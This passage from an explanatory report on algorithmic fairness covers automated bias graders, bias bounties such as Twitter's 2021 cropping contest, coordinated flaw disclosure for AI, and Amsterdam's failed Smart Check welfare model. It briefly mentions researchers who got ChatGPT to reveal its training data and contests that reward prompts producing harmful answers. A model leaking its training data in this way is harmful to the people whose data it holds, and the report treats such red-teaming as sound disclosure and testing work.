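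Anthropic tested for even-handedness and OpenAI for coverage, so a chatbot that wrote an equally one-sided essay for each party could do well on Anthropic's test but badly on OpenAI's. Anthropic separately recorded how often replies acknowledged opposing views, which was 46% for Opus 4.1 and 28% for Sonnet 4.5. Equal treatment can also be inaccurate when one side of a dispute has better evidence. Each company chose the standard for judging its own product. Both have since released newer models, so the scores only describe the models available in late 2025.

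### When the grader is biased

An automated grader can check thousands of replies a day, but its mistakes can outnumber the faults it is looking for. Suppose 10 replies in 10,000 contain a harmful stereotype. A grader that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 109 replies, of which about 100 are fine. From these flags, the operator would estimate a rate of 1.1%, which is 11 times the true rate.

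Grading mistakes are worse when their rate differs between groups. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of replies to men and 2% of replies to women, its errors create a gap of one percentage point, ten times the true rate of stereotypes. A monitor that tests for a gap will raise an alarm, and the alarm will be statistically correct because the grades do differ.

Companies usually check their graders against other graders or people. In Anthropic's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. Its grades for even-handedness agreed with GPT-5's 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1's 94% of the time, while human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time. This agreement between models suggests that the grader wasn't simply favoring its own company's models. But models learn from much of the same text, and may share a slant that comparing them wouldn't reveal. OpenAI's name study found that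 its grader matched human judgments more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial ones, so its results on race deserve less confidence.

The best protection is for people to grade a random sample of replies, both those the automated grader flagged and those it passed. The operator can then estimate how often the automated grader wrongly flags or passes replies for each group, and correct the totals. Shanmugam and colleagues' method suits this task because it combines a few human judgments with many automated scores. They tested it on comments that people had marked as toxic. The human graders should come from different groups and political camps, because people who think alike can agree even when they are wrong.

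### Studying conversations without reading them

Prepared tests cover only the questions someone thought to ask. Real conversations show how people use a chatbot, but they contain private details such as medical worries, family quarrels and business secrets. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to study these conversations. A language model summarizes the topic of each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Before any analyst sees the descriptions, the system drops groups with too few users and checks the descriptions for private information.

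An operator could use such a system to notice, for example, that many people ask the chatbot to compare job candidates, and then write a bias test for that task. The system is less useful for finding the bias itself. The rule that drops small groups protects privacy, but it can remove the only evidence that the chatbot treats speakers of a rare language badly. The summaries should also leave out race, which means nobody can use them to compare racial groups.

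### When the supplier replaces the model

Many companies build products on a chatbot model hosted by another company. When the supplier changes the model, the product can change even if the customer's own software stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The paper didn't measure bias, but a customer who had audited the March version for bias could not have assumed that the result still held in June.

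Replacing a model can also undermine an outside audit. Black and colleagues report that the lender Upstart agreed in 2020 to let a civil rights law firm investigate its model for racial discrimination. The investigators found that approval rates differed between Black and white applicants, and they tested many combinations of inputs to find a fairer model. They found a candidate, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model.

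Suppliers often let customers choose a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the supplier retires it. Before switching to a new version, these customers can run a fixed set of paired requests on both, much as the warehouse company reran old applications through both versions of its parser. The customer has to save the old version's replies, because nobody outside the supplier can reproduce them after the retirement date. The customer can also regrade the saved replies if the fairness standard or the grader changes.

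## Can outsiders find bias as they find security flaws?

An operator's monitor measures only the groups and metrics that somebody chose in advance. Users and independent researchers may notice other problems. Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, and a bias bounty likewise rewards them for finding and documenting bias in a system.

### How companies handle a reported security flaw

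A bug bounty starts with a published scope, which lists the systems outsiders may test and the flaws the company will pay for. The *Program Rules* of X, formerly Twitter, require a flaw to have a demonstrated effect on security, and exclude physical attacks and attempts to trick staff. Because testing another company's system can break its terms of use or the law, many companies also promise not to sue testers who follow the rules. The *Rules of Engagement* of GitHub, a code-sharing site, include such a promise, known as a legal safe harbor.

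Staff then triage each report, checking whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. X aims to reply within two business days, finish triage within ten and settle the reward within 14, but it sets no fixed time for the repair. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and reporters can't publish before X closes the report.

Many security researchers set a deadline themselves. In a practice called coordinated disclosure, they tell the company privately, wait for an agreed or customary period, and then publish. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data, told OpenAI, waited the standard 90 days and then published. The wait can be longer for hardware, whose makers may delay publication for months so that customers have time to install a patch, according to *Is Public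 Disclosure Right For You?* by HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others.

### What changes when the flaw is bias

| Step | For a security flaw | For bias |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | List the systems and kinds of flaw | Also publish the fairness standard |
| Legal protection | Allow testers to probe for weaknesses | Also allow them to collect many results automatically |
| Triage | Repeat the attack | Also check that the examples are typical |
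| Deadline | Allow time to write and test a patch | Allow time to collect new data and retrain, if necessary |
| Publication | Wait for the repair, so that attackers can't use the flaw | Publish sooner if people need the information to protect themselves |

Triage is the hardest of these steps to adapt. A single working attack proves that a security flaw exists, but a few mistakes don't prove that a machine-learning model is biased, because everyone expects a model to make some. Suppose a tester shows an image tool 1,000 pairs of faces, and it prefers the lighter face in 500 of them. A report containing only 20 of those 500 pairs would look damning, although the tool has no overall preference. A company can also wrongly dismiss a sound report as unrepresentative, and the reporter may be unable to rebut this if only the company has the full data.

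Paying only the first reporter also makes less sense for bias. A second report of the same security hole adds little, but if 100 people separately report that a chatbot gives worse answers in their dialect, that suggests the problem is widespread. There is also less reason to keep a bias secret. Usually nobody is trying to exploit it, so a long delay in disclosing it mainly protects the company's reputation, and people who don't know about the bias can't appeal or go elsewhere.

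### Twitter's week of outside testing

In 2020, Twitter users complained that the company's program for cropping photo previews was racially biased. The program predicted which part of a picture people would look at first and cropped around that point. According to Twitter, an internal study confirmed that the program didn't treat everyone fairly, and in May 2021 the company began showing ordinary photos uncropped on phones.

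Twitter (2021) then announced the industry's first bias bounty, which ran from July 30 to August 6. Anyone with a HackerOne account could download the model and cropping code, look for harms and submit an entry. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, describe the scoring. Harms that arose from ordinary photos earned more points than those that arose from doctored ones, and stereotyping or underrepresentation earned more than economic or psychological harm. Four judges then adjusted the score for factors such as severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence. Twitter paid $3,500 for first place, $1,000 for second, $500 for third, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and most generalizable entries.

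According to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*, the graduate student Bogdan Kulynych won first prize for finding that beauty filters could raise a face's score by making it slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned. The company HALT AI came second for showing that the program cropped out elderly and disabled people. DesignTAXI's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People* quotes Twitter's summaries of two more winning entries. One used bilingual memes to show that the program favored Latin script over Arabic, and the other found that it favored light-skinned emoji.

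Twitter's internal study had concentrated on race and gender. Outsiders then found biases involving age, disability and language in one week, for $7,000. This is good evidence that outsiders can find biases an internal team hasn't looked for. It is weaker evidence that a bounty leads to repairs, because Twitter had started to abandon automatic cropping before the contest. The company never held another public bias bounty. The contest announcement warned that Twitter would close any bias report sent to its permanent security program as "Not Applicable". The March 2025 version of X's security bounty rules still excludes problems with AI models and gives an email address for reporting them.

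### The Algorithmic Justice League's advice

In early 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League, an American research and advocacy group, published *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*, based partly on interviews with people who run security bounties. The report mainly argues that a bounty is only one part of a security program. Companies that use bounties well also have staff and routines for sorting reports and repairing flaws, which the group calls "digestive systems". Without them, a company could pay for bias reports and never act on them.

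The group recommends paying fairly and recruiting community advocates as well as computer scientists. It also wants better protection for people who test systems without an invitation. It is wary of the platforms that run bounties because their customers are the companies being tested. Those companies can influence a platform's decisions, including whether people who report problems may publish them.

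Kucenko and colleagues also report the group's criticisms of the Twitter contest. Twitter gave no reward or recognition to the users who had first complained, and it didn't publish the winners' scores. It also gave more points for harms that affected more people, which discouraged entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as transgender people.

### Who can enter?

Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found five programs, all run by American organizations:

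| Organizer and year | Task | Who could enter | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Find harms in the cropping program | Anyone with a HackerOne account | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Build a model that labels faces by skin tone, gender and age | No known restrictions | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Find discriminatory answers from a language model | People in the United States | $24,000 |
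| Bugcrowd, 2024 | Find bias in clients' language models | Selected security researchers | Vary with the bias found |
| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Various, including writing prompts that produce harmful answers | Mostly open; one contest required entrants to be adults and sign a waiver | About $10,000 per contest |

Only Twitter invited the public to look for bias in its own product. Some of the other contests hardly involved finding bias. One of Humane Intelligence's, for example, asked entrants to build a model that recognizes extremist images.

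Four of the programs were open to the public, but most winners had technical or quantitative backgrounds. The Defense Department's contest required no coding, yet a security professional, Keith Hoodlet, won it. He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!" Humane Intelligence tried to attract a wider range of people by offering separate prizes for beginners.

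All five programs used time-limited contests. Such a contest is a one-off audit with many auditors, so it can't detect fairness drift that starts after it closes. X's security bounty, by contrast, accepts reports all year.

Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, closed the last bias bounty on its own site in November 2025 and arranged to move the program in 2026 to Zindi, a platform for data science contests. It expects the move to cut costs and attract more people without advanced degrees. Entrants in one Zindi contest look for gaps in the US coverage of Overture Maps, a set of digital maps, and check how those gaps relate to social vulnerability, tribal lands and the risk of wildfire, heat and drought. The contest is also a trial of software that automatically scores submissions for bias. Automatic scoring makes many entries easier to handle, but it can reward only the kinds of bias its designers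 anticipated, while human judges can reward others, as Twitter's did with an entry about emoji.

Citizen Digital's *GSMA and Zindi launch African AI Safety Challenge to shape global standards* (2026) reports on a related contest to test language models across Africa's cultures and languages, which testers often neglect. The contest is about safety in general rather than bias in particular.

### A bounty that patches the model

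Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose a bounty in which software can judge the entries. An entrant submits a rule that defines a group and a new model that makes fewer errors on that group. The model proves that improvement is possible. Without this requirement, an entrant could claim a reward for pointing out that a face recognition system does badly on blurry pictures, a problem that may be impossible to fix.

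The organizer checks the claim on data it has kept back from the entrants. It multiplies the group's share of all cases by the reduction in the group's error rate to get the reduction in the overall error rate, and accepts the entry if that reduction exceeds a threshold. For an accepted entry, it patches the system so that people in the group get the new model's prediction and everyone else gets the old model's.

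The researchers tried a simplified version with 83 students in 36 teams, using American census data. The first two patches by one of the best teams changed the error rates as follows:

| | Men (52.38% of cases) | Women (47.62%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.66% | 27.19% | 27.96% |
| After the patch for men | 17.34% | 27.19% | 22.03% |
| After the patch for women | 17.34% | 16.58% | 16.98% |

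In the first round, the men's error rate fell by about 11.33 percentage points. Multiplying this by 0.5238 gives 5.93 points, which is how much the overall rate fell.

The men's patch couldn't affect the women, because the two groups don't overlap. When groups do overlap, a patch for one can harm another. Suppose the organizer has already accepted a patch for women, and an entrant now submits a model for people over 60. These are the numbers of errors per 1,000 people:

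| | 100 women over 60 | 200 men over 60 | 400 younger women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new patch | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| After the new patch | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| After the repair | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The patch reduces errors among people over 60 from 90 to 60, so the organizer accepts it. But errors among women rise from 50 to 70. The algorithm then compares the new system with every earlier version on each group that already has a patch. The previous version was better for women, so the algorithm sends all women back to it. This restores the women's error rate to 10% and also reduces errors among people over 60 as a whole to 40. The algorithm repeats the comparison until no earlier version is clearly better for any of these groups.

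The process has to end because every patch or repair lowers the overall error rate, which can't fall below zero. If each removes at least one percentage point, a system that starts at 27.96% can have at most 27 patches and repairs. Allowing for sampling error in the held-out data roughly doubles that limit. The organizer can also cap its budget in advance by paying in proportion to the error removed. At $1,000 per point, the total couldn't exceed $27,960.

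The protection for earlier groups still allows a group's error rate to rise by up to the threshold divided by the group's share of cases. With a threshold of one percentage point, the rate could rise by up to two points for a group that makes up half of all cases, and by up to 100 points for a group that makes up 1%, which makes the guarantee worthless for the smaller group. Under the paper's formula, the guarantee also requires more than a billion held-out cases for 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence. In the paper's experiments, about 4,400 to 39,000 were enough to keep the error rates of patched groups from rising, though the researchers measured this on the same cases that the algorithm used for its checks.

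Entrants would also earn little from helping small groups under proportional payment. The same student team's patch for people over 30 who worked without pay in a family business cut the group's error rate from 22.6% to 14.5%. But the group made up only 0.21% of cases, so the patch for men would have earned about 350 times as much. Twitter's scoring had a similar weakness.

Lowering error rates can also widen a fairness gap. The men's patch widened the gap in error rates between men and women from 1.5 percentage points to 9.9, although no woman was worse off. Under a standard that allowed a gap of five points, the original model would have passed and the patched one would have failed. The method doesn't address selection rates, and a patch for a racial group would make the system use race in its decisions, which American regulators have rejected in lending.

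Wrong or incomplete data cause further problems. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct for a sample that leaves out people or information about them. If a company's promotion records reflect managers' prejudice, an entrant could earn money for predicting that prejudice more accurately.

### Reporting flaws in general-purpose models

Chatbots need a broader method, because many of their faults are not wrong answers to a yes-or-no question. Cattell and colleagues propose a process based on the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and limits. They define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the stated purpose and scope. For example, the maker of an image generator might promise that it will show people in various careers in proportion to US demographics. A user who found that nearly all the doctors it generated were men could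 submit the prompts and pictures as evidence.

The company would first check whether the examples support the claim and then whether the behavior violates the card. If it rejected the report, the user could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could examine confidential data to see whether the user's examples were typical, which addresses the main difficulty of triage. After accepting a report, the company would keep the examples and rerun them on later versions of the model.

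The weakness of this proposal is that the company writes the card, so it can limit what outsiders can report by promising little. Cattell and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. When enough people use a model for a purpose the card doesn't mention, such as ranking job applicants, that use should come into scope. This would help with new uses but not with changes in the standard of bias. If the public came to see a previously accepted gap as unfair, the company could still reject reports about it by pointing to the old card. Outsiders would need a way to propose changes to the card.

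*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes a proposal by 34 authors. The proposal calls for a standard report form that includes how often the bad output appears, which would help expose hand-picked examples. It also calls for developers to offer a safe harbor, because a bias test usually needs many answers and their terms of service may prohibit "automatic data collection". A new coordination center would pass each report to every company affected, since similar models often share a flaw.

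Current arrangements fall far short of this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only three accept anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while one from MITRE, an American research organization, has 53. Many researchers who had found flaws didn't know where to send them. Longpre and colleagues built a single form with six required fields that can send a report to several organizations at once. Their form accepts any kind of flaw, so people can report bias without presenting it as a security problem. Longpre and colleagues improved the form by watching security researchers use it to report real flaws, but they haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

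### What incident databases record

Databases of AI failures preserve reports that might otherwise disappear. The AI Incident Database collects news stories, and the AI Vulnerability Database assesses open-source models. Cattell and colleagues criticize both for lacking coordinated disclosure and a way for developers to reply.

Relying on the news also affects which biases are recorded. Anyone on Twitter could see a badly cropped photo, but job applicants turned down by biased software see only the rejection. The number of entries therefore doesn't measure how common bias is. If entries about hiring software doubled in a year, the software might have become worse, more employers might have bought it, or more journalists might have taken an interest.

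An incomplete record can still be useful. A team planning a hiring tool can learn from other companies' failures without knowing how common they are, and journalists have uncovered biases, such as those in COMPAS, that operators didn't report. The AI Incident Database also accepts anonymous reports, which could help employees disclose problems that haven't reached the press. But finding out whether a gap is growing requires a monitor.

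### Unpaid work and company control

About 25 entrants in Twitter's contest received nothing, according to an article by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch that Kucenko and colleagues cite. They also cite the researcher Paola Lopez, who argues that Twitter gained knowledge from many unpaid people and strengthened its position in the debate about bias. A defender could answer that entrants knew the terms, and that security bounties also pay only for results. But in bias testing, paying only for discoveries fails to reward careful searches that find no gap, which are useful evidence, especially if the tester also reports how small a gap the search could have detected. It would be better to pay some testers for their time, as already happens in security.

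AlgorithmWatch also objected that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant program but not the ones that selected posts and targeted advertisements. Participants in a workshop on queer perspectives were concerned that a company running its own bounty has a conflict of interest. They wanted the affected communities to own the bounties, and warned that taking part could reveal someone's sexuality or expose them to abusive content.

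Companies have legitimate concerns too. Kucenko and colleagues mention floods of false reports, threats to security and entrants who demand more money to keep quiet. Tech Monitor adds that an organizer needs a process for duplicate and disputed reports and should say in advance what it can change. These concerns justify controlling access to private data and source code, but not giving the company the final say on whether a report is valid or whether the reporter may publish. An independent panel could make both decisions without releasing trade secrets.

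Even with better rules, outsiders would often find only part of a problem. If they had been allowed to submit paired résumés, they could have discovered that the warehouse company's hiring tool ignored some part-time jobs. But only the company had the applications needed to find that 80 women and 20 men missed an interview as a result. It therefore makes sense for a bounty to require the operator to measure each confirmed bias using its own records, publish the result for each group, and add the test to its regular monitoring.

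## How is a running system redesigned, and does it work?

When an operator confirms a bias, or a new fairness standard takes effect, it has to change a system that is still making decisions about people. A careful redesign has seven steps:

1. Decide who may set the standard.
2. Turn the standard into a metric, a list of groups and a tolerance.
3. Rescore logged decisions under it.
4. Choose a repair.
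5. Run the repaired system without consequences for anyone.
6. Release it in stages.
7. Review past decisions.

If the system has breached a standard already in force, the operator can go straight to choosing a repair.

### Who may set the standard?

Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, argues that neither designers nor their clients should decide alone which values a product serves. Asking everyone affected isn't enough either, since some people want others treated worse because of their race. He recommends that the people involved deliberate and give reasons. He also warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful participants and neglect everyone else's.

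The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) recommends a meeting of data scientists, decision makers and a representative sample of the people affected, who look at simulated results for different groups and discuss which mistakes would do the most harm. They then use a decision tree from the University of Chicago to choose a metric. If a flag leads to something unpleasant, such as an investigation, the tree points to measures of false positives. If it leads to help, such as a subsidy, the tree usually points to measures of the people the system missed.

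Amsterdam's own practice fell short of this. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, about its welfare model, Smart Check. The committee persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. But in March 2022 it called on the city to end the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued, and members of the elected city council learned of the project in March 2023, the month set for its live pilot. Nobody asked them to vote on it.

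Committee members could therefore influence the model's inputs but couldn't stop the project. Elected representatives seem the right people to decide whether a city should score its residents at all, and how many needless investigations it may cause, because they answer to the people who bear the burden. Staff can then work out the metric with the people affected. The law sets the minimum standard for a private company, which can adopt a stricter one.

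### From a new standard to a changed system

Suppose a city uses a model to pick benefit claims for investigation, under a standard that compares false discovery rates. The city council replaces this with a limit on the false positive share, the percentage of all claimants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. The gap between citizens and non-citizens may be at most two percentage points. Staff rescore last year's log, which covers 1,000 people from each group, and try a higher cut-off on the same claims:

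| | Citizens, old cut-off | Non-citizens, old cut-off | Citizens, higher cut-off | Non-citizens, higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 250 | 80 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 100 | 24 | 42 |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| False positive share | 6% | 10% | 2.4% | 4.2% |

With the old cut-off, the model passes the old standard and fails the new one by two points. The staff can calculate this because the city investigates everyone the model flags. They couldn't have calculated false positive rates from the log, because nobody investigated the unflagged claims.

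The higher cut-off narrows the gap between the rates at which non-citizens and citizens are wrongly flagged to 1.8 percentage points, so the model passes. But non-citizens are now 1.75 times as likely as citizens to be wrongly flagged, up from 1.67 times, so the result would have been worse if the council had set its tolerance as a ratio. The model also now misses 86 of the 240 claims it used to flag correctly, which the council should know before it approves the change.

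Last year's claimants may differ from this year's, so the city next runs the new version on incoming claims while the old procedure still makes the decisions. Investigators check a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims without knowing which were flagged, and their findings don't affect the claimants. If the results hold up, the new version takes over a random tenth of claims, then a larger share. The old procedure handles the rest, so a change in the season or the economy affects both, and the city can still compare them. Each stage has to last long enough to reveal a gap, which can take thousands of claims if the gap is small.

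Running the new version on last year's claims also identifies 94 people whom the city investigated needlessly and would have spared under the higher cut-off. The city can apologize to them, pay any benefit it delayed, and make sure the investigation doesn't count against them in a later model. The city also needlessly investigated another 66 people, who score above both cut-offs. They deserve an apology just as much, since the burden on them was the same.

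### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the training data | Past decisions favored one group | The effect on the chosen metric is indirect |
| Recalibrate the scores | Scores no longer match actual outcomes | A correction for everyone can leave a gap open |
| Move the cut-off | The scores are sound but the model flags too many or too few people | One cut-off may not close the gap, and separate ones treat people differently by group |
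| Change the inputs or labels | The model relies on an unfair input or predicts the wrong thing | It can take new records and a new model |
| Withdraw the system | The purpose is unacceptable, or repairs keep failing | The process that replaces it may also be biased |

Moving the cut-off is the quickest change because it requires no retraining. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) found that separate cut-offs for each group lost less accuracy than changing decisions at random. But separate cut-offs require the system to know a person's group whenever it makes a decision, which the law may forbid. Recalibration improved predictions for surgical patients at American veterans' hospitals but left some gaps open.

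Kamiran and Calders confirmed that a model can still discriminate after its developers delete sex or ethnicity from its inputs, because other inputs carry the same information. A more fundamental change is to replace the label the model is trained to predict. If the label "worth investigating" reflects investigators' prejudices, a city could instead train its model to predict whether a claim contained an error above a certain sum. The city would first have to gather those outcomes, preferably from claims picked at random.

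### Reweighting 100 cases

Reweighting leaves the records as they are but makes some count for more than others during training. Each case gets the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

P(group) is the group's share of all cases, P(label) is the share with that label, and P(group, label) is the share with both. The formula divides the share a combination would have if group and label were unrelated by its actual share.

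Take 100 past investigations, in which a positive label means that investigators found the application worth investigating:

| | Cases | Calculation | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 20 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.2 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Group A, negative | 40 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Group B, positive | 30 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Group B, negative | 10 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.1 | 2 | 20 |

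Before weighting, a third of group A and three-quarters of group B have positive labels. After weighting, half of each group does, so a model trained on these data is less likely to associate group B with positive labels. Kamiran and Calders also describe relabeling, which here would mean changing ten of group A's cases to positive and ten of group B's to negative. That produces the same balance, but the records would contain 20 findings that no investigator made. For training methods that can't use weights, they suggest copying some cases and deleting others.

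Whether this repairs the system depends on the accuracy of the original labels. Suppose prejudiced investigators wrongly gave ten people in group B positive labels and overlooked ten real cases in group A. The true rate is then 50% in both groups, and the weights restore it. If the labels were instead correct, a retrained model that flags half of each group, real cases first, flags 30 people in group A, ten of them wrongly, and 20 in group B, all of them correctly. False positives now make up 17% of group A and none of group B. The formula gives the same weights in both situations because it uses only the counts.

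The method is designed to equalize selection rates, so it may not help an operator who uses a different standard. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) makes the same point about sample weights in its subtitle, "Effectiveness Depends on the Fairness Objective".

Weights can also go out of date. If half of each group's new cases are positive and the operator retrains with the old weights, group A's positive rate will appear to be 67% and group B's 25%, a large gap in the opposite direction. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) describes a version for live systems that updates the weights after every case, gives recent cases more influence and keeps each weight within set limits.

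Kamiran and Calders evaluated their methods on stored data, such as 48,842 census records, and set some of the records aside for testing, so the people in the test came from the same population as those in the training data. Once a system is live, the people it assesses may come from a different population. As Galdón-Clavell notes, there is little evidence on how public agencies' AI systems behave in use, and some well-known evaluations concern models that no agency deployed, so Amsterdam's experience is unusually valuable.

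### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applicants to investigate. That year the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, many of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and treat groups fairly.

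Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose the false positive share as its metric. The handbook's decision tree leads to that metric only if the operator trusts its labels, and Amsterdam knew that its own were subjective. For doubtful labels, the handbook instead suggests testing whether a decision would change if the person belonged to another group.

The city then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants and was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few operators do before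 introducing a model, and found the opposite bias.

To repair the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among applicants whom investigators had found worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the opposite among the rest. These are the same directions as in the 100-case example, with Western applicants as group A. The nationality gap almost disappeared on the test applications. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

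The repair had the side effect of widening the gap in false discovery rates. It also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it calls trade-offs between metrics mathematically guaranteed. The city hadn't checked how the model treated parents, and it did not try to correct the bias against men.

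From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened real applications, nearly 1,600 in all. (The Dutch government's register of algorithms dates the pilot from April to July.) The results reversed:

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More wrong flags for Dutch applicants | More for women |
| First model | 30% more likely for non-Dutch applicants | 14% more likely for men |
| Reweighted model, test applications | Nearly equal | Still more likely for men |
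| Reweighted model, live pilot | More likely for Dutch applicants | 22% more likely for women |

The model also failed at its main task. It sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

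### Why did the gap reverse?

Nobody has established the cause. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was probably too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants, so the model had learned to greatly overestimate how many applicants were worth investigating. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but a low one doesn't explain why Dutch applicants and women fared worse.

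The reweighting may have gone too far, as it does in the 100-case example when the labels are correct. But the same model had treated the nationality groups almost equally on the earlier applications, so something else must have differed in the pilot. The pilot's applicants applied more than a year later and may have had different circumstances. The investigators may also have judged flags differently once their decisions had consequences. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator clears the applicant, so a model would appear biased against women if investigators cleared women more readily. The pilot's errors were skewed in the same direction as the caseworkers', which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

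Chance could account for some of the difference. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. A fair model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, which is also 22% more, a fair model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in thirty.

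European data protection law barred Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual applicants' records, so its reporters wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data. The staff sent back counts of right and wrong decisions for applicants grouped in eight ways, including by sex, age and citizenship. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this arrangement is the first of its kind, as far as the reporters know.

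The evidence has weaknesses. The reporters had to trust the city's figures, though they saw no sign of tampering and the results largely matched unpublished internal reports. The city couldn't reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall findings were the same.

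The pilot's design made the reversal harder to explain. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model. If so, the city had a comparison that Lighthouse Reports' analysis doesn't include. Randomly splitting applications between the model and the caseworkers, without telling investigators which had flagged each one, would have ruled out several possible causes.

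### Designing for the next standard

Smart Check's standard stayed the same throughout. If it had also changed, the city would have had to redesign the system again. Van der Weij and colleagues recommend three ways to make such changes easier, each with a drawback.

Adaptable design makes the product itself easy to change. In a benefits model, the cut-off, the groups and the tolerance can be settings that staff change without retraining, and the software can store original applications for rescoring. This takes extra work that may never be needed, and the stored applications are a privacy risk. Adjustable settings also create more versions to test, since three settings with four options each give 64 combinations. They also make it easy for an operator to loosen its tolerance, so the system should record who changed each setting and why.

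Flexibility in use means that people can use a product differently without changing it. The authors' example is a thermostat that residents can adjust by hand. A benefits office could stop treating the model's flags as grounds for investigation the day a new standard took effect, and use them only to decide which files get a second reader. But outcomes would then depend on the staff, who may bring back the bias the model was meant to avoid, so a monitor has to measure their final decisions as well as the model's flags. Smart Check had some of this flexibility. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes one employee who checked whether each flagged application deserved an investigation, another who investigated, and a third who made the final decision.

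Value robustness means that a design remains good enough if people later rank or interpret values differently. *Designing value robust circular systems through changeability* explains that a system can achieve this either by changing or by having enough margin built in that it doesn't need to. Van der Weij and colleagues suggest listing several sets of values that people might hold and choosing the design that scores best on average across them. For fairness standards, an average can mislead. Suppose a city compares two models, and any future standard is likely to tolerate a gap of six percentage points:

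| Gap between groups, in points | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (today's standard) | 1 | 5 |
| False positive rate | 2 | 5 |
| False discovery rate | 12 | 6 |
| Average | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Model 1 has the better average but would fail if a court or regulator turned to false discovery rates. Model 2 would pass under all three standards. Van de Poel describes a rule that suits this case better: set a minimum requirement for each value and accept any design that meets them all. But Model 2 is worse for people today, because its selection-rate gap is five points when one point was possible. That is hard to justify for a standard that may never be adopted, unless the change is already under discussion. The approach also protects only against standards that somebody thought to list.

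The strategies can conflict. Van der Weij and colleagues point out that engineers sometimes make a product reliable in many conditions by giving users fewer ways to alter it, which makes it harder to adapt when values change. They also recommend trying new technology on a small scale first, because a large introduction is difficult to reverse. Amsterdam tested Smart Check in a three-month pilot, so the city could stop using it without rebuilding its welfare office.

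### When should an operator stop repairing?

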